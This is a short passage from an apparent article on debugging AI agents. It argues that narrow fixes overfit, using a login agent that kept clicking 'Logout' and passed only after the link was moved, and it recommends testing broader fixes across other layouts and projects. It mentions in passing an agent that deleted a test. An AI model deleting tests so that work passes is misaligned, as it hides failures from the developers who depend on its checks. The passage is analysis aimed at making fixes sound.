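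Fixes made for single cases may also overfit, working for that case and nowhere else. The login agent's developer, for example, added three harmless links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first place to fourth, and the agent then passed all 26 runs. At the old failure rate, the chance of that was less than 1 in 250,000, so the position of the link clearly mattered. But the agent still couldn't detect when it had finished. It just had something harmless to click on, and another page layout could bring the failure back.

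This is a good objection to narrow fixes, but the investigation also makes a broader fix possible. After reading the trajectories, the developer could have the harness end the run as soon as the page shows a successful login, and then try this on websites with different layouts. Similarly, a company whose agent has deleted a test should try its repair on other projects and other failing tests before closing the case.
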